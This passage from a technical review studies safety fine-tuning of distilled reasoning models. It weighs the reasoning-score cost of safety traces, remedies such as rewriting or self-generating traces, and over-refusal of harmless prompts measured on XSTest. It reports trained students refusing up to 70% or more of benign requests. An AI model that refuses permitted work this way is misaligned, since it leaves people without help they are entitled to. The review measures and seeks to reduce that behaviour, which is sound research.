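The share of examples is also a poor measure of the safety traces' weight in training. DeepSeek's examples average about 5,400 tokens and STAR-1's average 359. If every token counts equally in the loss, 40,000 traces of STAR-1's length would be 4.8% of the examples but only 0.3% of the training signal. s1.1-7B also started from an instruct model that already refused most direct requests. A pretrained model has less refusal behavior to preserve, so it may need more safety traces at any scale.

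No published study appears to have varied the share of safety traces in a reasoning mix near this size. The closest large-scale example is *Olmo 3* (2025), which fine-tuned a pretrained 7B model on a broad collection of reasoning traces. The model scored 65.8 on the paper's safety tests, compared with 54.0 for DeepSeek's 7B student and 31.6 for OpenThinker3-7B, another open reasoning model. Latif and colleagues found that the same stage cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 8.9%. Large-scale reasoning training can therefore make a model much safer. But these results come from one finished mix, and the models differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much safety data is needed.

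Lu and colleagues' 1,000 refusals in 21,000 examples happen to match the 4.8% share, but 1,000 is also large enough to work if the number matters rather than the share. A fairly cheap experiment could test which matters more. A builder could train one student model on 20,000 reasoning traces plus 50 safety traces, and another on the same 20,000 plus 1,000 safety traces. If both refused equally well, the number would matter more than the share, and a mix of 800,000 might need far fewer than 40,000 safety traces.

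## What safety traces cost in reasoning performance

Safety training can make a student worse at the mathematics and code it learned from its teacher. Huang and colleagues named this loss the "safety tax", and estimates of its size vary widely. Wang and colleagues trained five R1-distilled students on STAR-1's 1,000 examples and measured an average loss of 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same examples and measured a loss of 17.1 points.

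The table lists the main results as average reasoning scores. Each study used its own set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Student | Safety data | Learning rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.4% | 57.4% | −3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 32B | STAR-1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 74.8% | 76.1% | +1.3 |
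| Jiang and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | SafeChain (40,000) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.6% | 58.2% | +4.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-distilled 8B | SafeChain (40,000) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.5% | 54.3% | +5.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain (1,000) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4% | 56.3% | −7.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4% | 32.5% | −30.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8% | 40.7% | −17.1 |
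| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8% | 21.1% | −36.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.8% | 18.5% | −39.3 |

Every trace in DirectRefusal is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" After training on this dataset, s1.1-32B averaged 32.5% on reasoning, below the 40.8% of the instruct model it came from, so the safety training removed more reasoning performance than the earlier reasoning training had added.

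Chance, cut-off responses, the strength of the training and the wording of the traces could each explain part of the disagreement.

### Chance

The largest gain in any of these studies is on AIME, which has 30 problems. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 8B student's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after training on SafeChain, which means it solved 13 problems instead of 5. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

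$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives standard errors of 6.8 points for the first score and 9.0 for the second. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 11.3 points, so the rise of 26.7 points is about 2.4 standard errors.

That is weaker evidence of a real gain than it would normally be, because this is the largest of twelve changes in the paper (six tests for each of two students), and the largest of many changes is the most likely to be a fluke. The starting score is also suspiciously low. Before any safety training, the same student scored 33.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests, 39.2% in those of Zhang, Loye and colleagues, and 47.5% in *ThinkSafe*. Compared with these, 43.3% is no clear improvement. The 7B student's AIME score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a loss of two problems.

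The 7B student's gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, has a similar problem. SafeChain raised its score from 39.0% to 63.4%, but Wang and colleagues measured 73.8% for the student before this training. Training on GPT-3.5's short answers raised the score almost as much, to 62.2%, so the gain probably comes from something like the format of the code rather than better reasoning. On the harder LiveCodeBench, SafeChain changed neither student's score by more than 0.3 points.

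The next table gives the standard error of a single score when a model answers each question once and gets half of them right. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times as large.

| Test | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 9.1 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (one common selection) | 166 | 3.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points |
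| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 1.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in 14 subjects) | 12,032 | 0.5 points |

Averaging over tests doesn't remove the problem, because a simple average gives AIME as much weight as MMLU-Pro. For the 7B student, the change in Wang and colleagues' five-test average has a standard error of about 3 points, and AIME accounts for three quarters of the variance. The 3.0-point loss at 7B and the 1.3-point gain at 32B could therefore both be noise. Over all five students, the average loss is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. The changes on MMLU-Pro are measured more precisely, and they ranged from −1.3 to +1.2 points across the five students.

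A later retest found somewhat larger losses. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared STAR-1 versions of three R1-distilled students with the originals. The STAR-1 versions' average scores were 2.5 points lower at 1.5B, 4.0 at 7B and 4.7 at 14B. The 14B student's MATH-500 score fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, a drop of three standard errors. STAR-1 therefore probably does lower these students' scores, but most likely by only a few points.

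The 7.1-point loss that Huang and colleagues report with SafeChain is also less certain. It is an average over three tests, including AIME, and has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The best evidence for a real loss is the fall on MATH-500 from 91.6% to 87.4%, which is a little over two standard errors. But chance can't explain the losses with DirectRefusal, which cut the same student's MATH-500 score from 91.6% to 48.8%.

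### Responses cut off before the answer

Xie and colleagues limited the trace and answer together to 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average over 6,000 tokens, so a student model that reasons in this style will often reach the limit before it answers.

Their MMLU-Pro scores suggest that many responses never reached an answer. Qwen's 7B instruct model scored 57.4%, while s1.1-7B, the same model after reasoning training, scored 28.7%. Unfinished responses are a much more likely explanation than a thousand reasoning traces erasing half of the model's knowledge. After training on R1-ACT, the score was 4.3%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and a model can only score as low as 4.3% if many of its responses contain no usable answer.

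The limit doesn't explain the whole loss. School word problems rarely need 5,000 tokens, yet s1.1-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 66.3% after training on STAR-1 and to 26.6% after training on DirectRefusal. Leaving out MMLU-Pro also reduces the average loss from STAR-1 only slightly, from 17.1 points to 16.8.

A tight limit on output length can also hide a loss in reasoning ability. If safety training shortens a student's traces, more of them will fit within the limit, so the student's score may hold steady even though it would have fallen under a longer limit.

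### The strength of the training

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the student's weights. Huang et al. and Xie et al. used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the 1 × 10⁻⁵ used by Wang et al. and Jiang et al. All the large drops in reasoning performance in the first table occurred in runs at the higher rate.

These studies also differ in other ways, so an experiment that changes only the learning rate is better evidence. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7B student at several rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, using three kinds of safety trace. The safest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, also gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. The lowest rate preserved only slightly more reasoning ability, and higher rates damaged it. The paper misprints one of the rates, so it isn't clear whether 5 × 10⁻⁵ was tested. The results still show that a higher learning rate than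 necessary can damage reasoning without improving safety.

At their chosen settings, most kinds of trace cost little. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench, with AIME repeated four times.

| Training data | 7B student | 8B student | 32B student | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 47.2% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Default | 58.8% | 45.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| RealSafe | 58.6% | 46.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
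| Improved | 58.9% | 41.9% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| Short | 59.7% | 42.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Template | 57.4% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Empty | 58.4% | 44.3% | 54.4% | 66.8% |

The only large losses came from refusals with empty traces, and each was mostly confined to either mathematics or coding. The 32B student's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B lost more than half of its LiveCodeBench score and almost none of its mathematics score. General damage to the weights should affect every test, so it is more likely that each model had learned to skip its trace on certain kinds of problem.

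*ThinkSafe* provides further evidence that the training method matters. With LoRA, which trains only a few added weights, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by at most 4.7 points in seven models, compared with 30.9 and 39.3 points in the experiments that updated all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. But the LoRA training also had less effect on safety. DeepSeek's 1.5B student gave harmful responses to 82.1% of StrongREJECT prompts before training on DirectRefusal and 82.8% afterwards, so it kept most of its reasoning performance without learning to refuse.

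The size of the drop in reasoning performance is also hard to reproduce. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate. Afterwards, the two groups measured nearly identical GPQA scores (35.35% and 35.4%) but very different MATH-500 scores (48.8% and 74.4%). Some unreported difference in training or evaluation must explain the gap.

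Some student models may lose their reasoning ability more easily than others. The s1.1 models learned to reason from about a thousand traces and the R1-distilled models from 800,000, so the s1.1 models' reasoning could be easier to disrupt. The evidence is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by 23.2 points for s1.1-32B and 15.2 for DeepSeek's 32B student, but by only 14.6 for LIMO, which had learned from just 817 examples.

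### Traces unlike the student's own writing

The learning rate can't explain differences between datasets used at the same rate. Huang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 SafeChain examples lowered GPQA scores by 7.1 points for s1.1-32B and 8.1 for LIMO, but by only 1.0 for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. They suggested that SafeChain was more familiar to the DeepSeek model because DeepSeek's distilled 70B model had generated it.

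The idea is plausible, but this result supports it only weakly. A 1.0-point change on GPQA is two questions, and the gap of about six points between DeepSeek's student and s1.1-32B has a standard error of about seven points. LIMO's result also shows that a model can get worse at reasoning without becoming safer, since its rate of harmful answers was 29.5% before the training and 30.5% afterwards.

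Xie and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having s1.1-7B answer MATH-500 problems before and after safety training and measuring how similar the responses were. As the number of DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600, the responses became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

This correlation doesn't show that unfamiliar text caused the loss. Low similarity may be another symptom, since a student that has stopped working through problems will write different responses. Replacing original examples with versions in the student's own words is a better test. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The 29.0% result seems to come from the same condition as the earlier 16.4%, which suggests that results vary by a dozen points between runs, but the 37-point gain is much larger.

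*ThinkSafe* measured how unfamiliar the training text was before any training took place, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here p_ref is the untrained student. A perplexity of 7 means predicting each token is about as hard for the student as choosing among seven equally likely ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on safety traces the model had generated itself. Yet training on STAR-1 didn't lower that model's reasoning average, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%. So training on unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce reasoning performance, at least when the training is gentle.

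Training on safety traces can cause a large loss in reasoning performance. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B student were each trained on data the other had generated. Both became worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 22.6 points to about 42%. The data included responses to harmless prompts, so Qwen3-1.7B may have lost some of those points by imitating a weaker model. Imitation can't explain the whole drop, though, because the model it was imitating scored 54%.

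The learning rate and the wording of the traces probably both contribute to the loss in reasoning performance, with each increasing the harm from the other. The largest losses came from updating all the weights at a high learning rate on text the student model would never generate, such as the same one-line trace repeated a thousand times.

### Rewriting the traces in the student's own words

Xie and colleagues' remedy, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the student reword an existing set of safety traces before training on them. The procedure has four steps.

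1. Give the student an original trace and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words. The instruction includes the trace but not the harmful request, so the student has nothing to comply with.
2. Do the same for the final answer, separately.
3. Reject any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens, or that contains phrases showing that the student is commenting on the rewriting task. Use the original text in its place.
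4. Fine-tune the student on the result in the usual way.

In symbols, with f_θ for the student and p_cot and p_ans for the two instructions, the rewrites are

$$\tilde y^{\text{cot}}\sim f_\theta(\,\cdot\mid y^{\text{cot}},p_{\text{cot}}),\qquad \tilde y^{\text{ans}}\sim f_\theta(\,\cdot\mid y^{\text{ans}},p_{\text{ans}})$$

and the text used for training is

$$(\tilde y^{c})^{*}=\begin{cases}\tilde y^{c} & \text{if it passes both checks}\\ y^{c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c\in\{\text{cot},\text{ans}\}$$

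The table gives results for s1.1-7B, which started with a reasoning average of 57.8% and a safety rate of 38.3%.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety rate, original | Safety rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss from the two datasets with stock sentences but only a little of the loss from STAR-1, whose traces already varied. All three students still ended 9 to 16 points below where they started. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also lowered the safety rate on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%. The results for s1.1-32B followed the same pattern. DirectRefusal lowered its reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0%. Rewriting raised the average to 60.1% but lowered the safety rate on WildJailbreak from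 91.6% to 82.0%.

Rewriting also replaces one repeated sentence with a thousand different ones, and this variety alone might explain some of the benefit. Having a different model rewrite the same traces would separate the effect of variety from that of familiarity, because the text would be varied but still unfamiliar.

The best result came from combining rewritten traces with gentler training. QLoRA training on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, using a single graphics card, raised s1.1-7B's safety rate to 98.7%. Its reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above its starting point. The original examples had not made the model safer, but they had not lowered its reasoning average either. The learning rate was only 1 × 10⁻⁵, so a student can learn to refuse even with a low rate and a small set of trained weights.

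### Having the student write its own safety traces

*ThinkSafe* trains the student without the original traces. It instructs the student to write refusals, filters them, and then trains the student on them with the instruction removed. For harmless prompts, the student trains on its normal responses, which should help preserve its existing behavior. The prompts come from SafeChain, and the training uses LoRA for three passes.

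The paper justifies this with a result about the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training responses and the student's own. Let α be the share of the student's own responses to a prompt that the filter accepts, and let p_ref⁺ be the distribution of those accepted responses. For any set of training responses r that all pass the filter,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

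The first term is the unavoidable penalty for excluding unsafe responses. It is 0.11 if the filter accepts 90% of responses and 1.61 if it accepts 20%. The second term is the added penalty for training on text the student did not generate, and it is zero only if the training responses follow the student's own distribution of accepted responses.

On harmless prompts, *ThinkSafe* meets this condition exactly. On harmful prompts it doesn't, because the instruction to refuse changes which safe responses the student tends to write. Its data is then closer to the student than a teacher's data only if that change is small enough. The result also applies only to the training data, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the trained student keeps its reasoning ability.

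The next table compares methods on DeepSeek's student models. The reasoning scores are averages over four tests. Each question was answered eight times, which makes the scores more reliable than those from single answers. The harmful response rate is the average across StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench.

| Training data | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 8B | Harmful, 1.5B | Harmful, 7B | Harmful, 8B |
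|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 69.2% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 57.9% | 52.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 52.9% | 67.6% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 45.4% | 21.9% |
| SafeChain | 53.5% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| STAR-1 | 52.2% | 68.2% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 49.9% | 14.1% |
| ThinkSafe | 57.3% | 69.6% | 67.6% | 55.9% | 39.2% | 24.9% |

Students trained on their own traces kept their reasoning ability at all three sizes. The 1.5B student gained 3.5 points, but mostly on AIME, so the gain may not be real. STAR-1 made the 8B student safer than ThinkSafe did but lowered its reasoning score by about three points.

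The safety results are less impressive. The 7B student still responded harmfully to 39.2% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' version of STAR-1, which trained all the weights, made the same student safe on 93.3% of a different set of prompts. ThinkSafe worked much better on Qwen3-8B, where harmful responses fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and the reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Qwen3 models of this size could already refuse most direct harmful requests, while DeepSeek's smaller students had received much less safety training.

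Removing the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals made the 8B student less safe and lowered its reasoning average from 67.6% to 64.1%. The paper suggests that reasoning on harmless prompts but not on harmful ones disrupts the general habit of reasoning. This fits Zhang, Loye and colleagues' results with empty traces.

Self-generation also takes little compute. For Qwen3-0.6B, writing the data took 0.45 hours and training took 2.6 hours on two graphics cards, while reinforcement learning on the same prompts took 21.3 hours. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly higher reasoning average (45.7% compared with 44.0%) but a less safe model. A variant of ThinkSafe that also penalises the student for changing its token probabilities on harmless responses reached a reasoning average of 45.5% in 3.45 hours.

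### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax formally. If J_r(θ) is the expected reasoning score of a model with weights θ, and θ₀ are the weights before safety training, the tax is

$$\mathcal{T}_r(\theta;\theta_0)=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

The definition is clear about what to compare, but it counts every gain as zero, which inflates the average measured tax when tests are noisy. Suppose safety training has no real effect and the measured change has a standard error of 3 points. Half of all evaluations will show a loss by chance and the other half will count as zero, so the average measured tax will be about 1.2 points. It's better to report the change with its sign.

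Their method, SAVeR², begins with a short round of fine-tuning on safety traces for 100 STAR-1 prompts. It then switches to reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful prompt four scores:

- whether the trace assesses the request's safety
- whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the trace and answer agree
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice

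Training also includes mathematics, code and general questions with checkable answers, so the model is rewarded for reasoning well throughout. Safety and reasoning may still pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients for the two goals. When they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

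$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction removes only the component of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the tax. Their mathematical guarantee is weaker, covering only the first-order effect of each small step on reasoning problems like those in training. The measured changes were small, though. The reasoning average rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5B student and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B, and fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7B. When they applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

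The gradient correction's contribution is unclear. Without it, the 7B student scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, where the difference is only two problems. Leaving out the reasoning data lowered the same scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points. Mixing in reasoning problems may therefore provide much of the protection, and it is far simpler. The method also needs a strong model to grade responses throughout training and eight high-end GPUs even for the small students. Rewritten or self-generated traces are therefore more practical to try first.

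### How to check the cost in a new student

The published figures depend too much on the student model and the training settings to predict how safety traces will affect a new student's reasoning performance. A builder can measure the effect as follows.

1. Keep a copy of the student from before the safety training. Test both versions with the same prompts, temperature, answer checker and length limit. Allow about 32,000 tokens, as DeepSeek did in training, and count the responses that reach the limit.
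2. Choose the tests before looking at any results. Run MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, plus a large test such as MMLU-Pro to detect small changes. Use AIME only with many answers per problem. DeepSeek used 64.
3. Compare the two versions question by question. For question i, let b_i and a_i be the shares of correct answers before and after the training, and let d_i = a_i − b_i. The change is the average of the d_i, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n:

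$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions once before safety training and once after, and the training makes 70 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. The change is −3.0 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is good evidence of a loss. Treating the two scores (80% before and 77% after) as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.8, and the same loss would look like possible noise.
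4. Report each test separately, with its standard error, before giving any average.
5. Sort the newly wrong responses by what went wrong. If the trace is missing or much shorter than before, the student has stopped reasoning, and more varied traces or traces in its own words may help. If it refused a mathematics problem, it has learned to refuse too broadly. If it ran out of tokens, raise the limit and test again. Only the remaining errors suggest that it has become worse at reasoning.
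6. Train a control version for the same number of updates on the student's own responses to harmless prompts. If it loses as much as the safety-trained version, the extra training caused the loss, not the safety traces.
7. Repeat the safety training at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and measure safety and reasoning each time. Among the versions that are safe enough, keep the one that lost the least reasoning, then train it again with a different random seed to check the result.

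## Keeping the student from refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also cause over-refusal. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their words, but the second is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. A student whose safety training contained only harmful prompts is likely to refuse both.

### Why refusals spread

When every training prompt is harmful, every trace that raises a safety concern ends in a refusal. The student never sees a trace in which the concern turns out to be mistaken. If w means that the trace raises a concern, the student's chance of refusing a prompt x is

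$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=P(w\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid w,x)+P(\bar w\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid \bar w,x)$$

An alarming word in a harmless prompt x raises P(w | x), the probability that the student writes a safety concern w in its reasoning. In the training data, P(refuse | w, x) is always 1, meaning that every response with such a concern ends in a refusal. The student can therefore fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever it starts to write about safety.

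Training can make a student refuse harmless requests even when the data contains no refusals. SAFEPATH's training examples stop after an eight-token instruction to think about safety, yet students trained on them also refuse many harmless prompts. These students probably already tended to refuse when they reasoned about safety, and the training made them do so more often.

Lu and colleagues found a related cause in ordinary chat models. Training a model to give the refusal y to a harmful prompt x also changes the probability of that refusal for any other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

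$$\Delta P(y\mid x')\propto K(x',x)$$

K is large when training on the two prompts pushes the model's weights in similar directions. Lu and colleagues measured K throughout safety training, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that resemble them and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high from the start and barely changed, so refusals of both rose together. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% during training. This analysis covers only the first token of the response. A reasoning student can use the whole trace to correct a false alarm, but it needs examples of how to do so.

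### How often students refuse harmless requests

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports how often DeepSeek's 7B student and two safety-trained versions of it refused XSTest's harmless prompts. The original refused 1.6% of them, the STAR-1 version 36.4% and the SAFEPATH version 41.2%. Two other groups measured 30.0% and 34.0% for a 7B student trained on STAR-1, so the refusal rate for this model is fairly well established.

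In and colleagues measured over-refusal in five R1-distilled students, before and after training on their own ALTTRAIN data and on three other datasets.

| Training data | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SafeChain (40,000) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 72.4% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| STAR-1 | 64.0% | 30.0% | 21.2% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
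| ALTTRAIN | 69.6% | 31.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 11.2% |

Over-refusal is much worse in small students, and the kind of trace seems to matter less. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence, STAR-1 cites written policies and ALTTRAIN gives a one-sentence reason, but the 7B student refused about 30% of harmless prompts after training on any of them. All or nearly all of the prompts in these three datasets are harmful. By contrast, more than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, and training on it caused almost no over-refusal. However, the SafeChain students still complied with 59% to 72% of harmful requests, so they had learned little caution of any kind.

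### What counts as a refusal

XSTest sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Full compliance means any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. A response that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal, and one that refuses but then answers counts as a partial refusal.

Over-refusal rates can differ by several points depending on how researchers count partial refusals. After training on RealSafe-R1's data, the 1.5B student fully refused 72.0% of harmless prompts and partially refused another 9.6%. Its over-refusal rate is 72.0% if only full refusals count, 76.8% if partial refusals count half (as in STAR-1's evaluation), and 81.6% if they count in full. Most students give fewer partial refusals, so the counting method usually matters less.

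A much larger disagreement concerns the 7B version of RealSafe-R1. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that it fully refused 88.8% of the 250 harmless prompts, but Zhang, Loye and colleagues reported 36.0% for the same model on 150 of them. The 100 missing prompts can't explain the difference, because even if the model had refused all of them, its rate on the full set would be only 61.6%. The first group sampled several responses at a temperature of 0.6 and the second took one response at zero, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap of over 50 points, so the cause remains unclear.

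Single results are also less precise than they look. With 250 prompts, a rate of 36.4% has a standard error of about 3 points, and training adds more variation. The 7B student's over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4% when In and colleagues reworded the fixed final sentence in ALTTRAIN's refusals, and was 23.6% when a different model wrote the assessments of harm. Details like these could easily account for a ten-point difference between two datasets.

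### Refusing more or judging better

An evaluator can compare the rate at which a student refuses XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts with the rate at which it refuses the harmless ones. If the student merely refuses more of everything, the gap between the two rates won't grow. The table shows the full refusal rates that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured before and after training on RealSafe-R1's data, and the gaps calculated from them.

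| Student | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| 7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| 8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| 14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| 32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The three larger students became better at separating the two kinds of prompt, though they still made mistakes. The 32B student, for example, refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan". The 1.5B student did not improve. By these figures the 7B student got worse, although the other group's much lower refusal rate casts doubt on that result. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the students over-refused because their 15,000 examples contain no harmless prompts.

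Training a student on refusals can make it refuse harmless prompts without making it safer. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student on refusals with empty traces, its average attack success rate did not fall, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 10.0%.

Fu and colleagues also tested judgement by giving models harmful objectives that were either stated outright or only implied by scattered information that the models had to piece together.

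| 7B student | Safe when stated | Safe when implied | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| With SAFEPATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |

"Safe" here means that a judge did not find that the response fulfilled the harmful objective, so a confused response also counts as safe. The original student was safer on the most complicated version of the task (47.5%) than on the simplest (29.0%), probably because it sometimes did not work out the objective. The rate of deliberate refusals may therefore be lower than these figures.

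The students became safer on implied objectives after training. But the STAR-1 student still carried out nearly half of the harmful objectives that it had to infer, and it refused more than a third of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded. If the training had mainly improved the students' judgement, they should have recognised more implied harm without refusing many more harmless prompts.

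The two safety-trained students also show that over-refusal is a poor guide to this kind of safety. The SAFEPATH student refused only 12 more of the 250 harmless prompts than the STAR-1 student but was 27 points safer on implied objectives. More reasoning may help. When Fu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from low to high, its safety rate on implied objectives rose from 27.0% to 80.4%. They didn't report how many harmless prompts it refused at each setting, so some of that gain could come from greater caution.

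### Adding harmless look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to add benign counterexamples. Wang and colleagues made theirs from STAR-1's own prompts:

1. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with similar wording. In one of the samples in its instructions, breaking into a house becomes breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet.
2. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each new request.
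3. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5 on safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer. Wang and colleagues kept the 915 that got full marks on all three.

They then trained two students on STAR-1 with and without these examples. The starting scores match those of the 7B and 8B students.

| Average of two students | STAR-1 alone | With 915 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered (partial refusals count half) | 68.9% | 78.1% |
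| Safety rate | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Reasoning average | 56.3% | 57.2% |

The students answered more harmless prompts, but their unsafe responses also rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. The small gain in reasoning is well within the noise. Even with almost as many harmless examples as harmful ones, the students failed to answer about 22% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

The counterexamples may have been too easy. The instruction required GPT-4o to write requests that would not look suspicious even to someone unwilling to help. This rules out the harder cases, such as a parent asking which household products are poisonous.

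In the published example, the original request was for help sending a virus to a boss, and the harmless version asks how to email the boss a link to computer security tips. R1's trace starts planning the email without any check for harm. A trace like this can lower P(w | x), the chance that an innocent prompt raises a concern, but not P(refuse | w, x), the chance that a raised concern leads to a refusal, because it never shows a concern being dismissed. To lower the second probability, a trace would have to mention the resemblance to a phishing email, explain why the request is harmless and then answer it. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of trace, so the advantage of the second kind is only a prediction. Builders should also read a sample of the traces that pass the filter, since GPT-4o gave this one full marks even though it refers twice to an "example response" that the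 user never supplied.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues included 100 harmless examples in each training set, all of them XSTest prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had answered. Adding these examples reduced the 7B student's refusal rate on harmless prompts from as high as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, depending on the kind of trace. It also raised the attack success rate from between 1.3% and 2.0% to between 4.0% and 7.3%, a few more successes out of 150 attacks.

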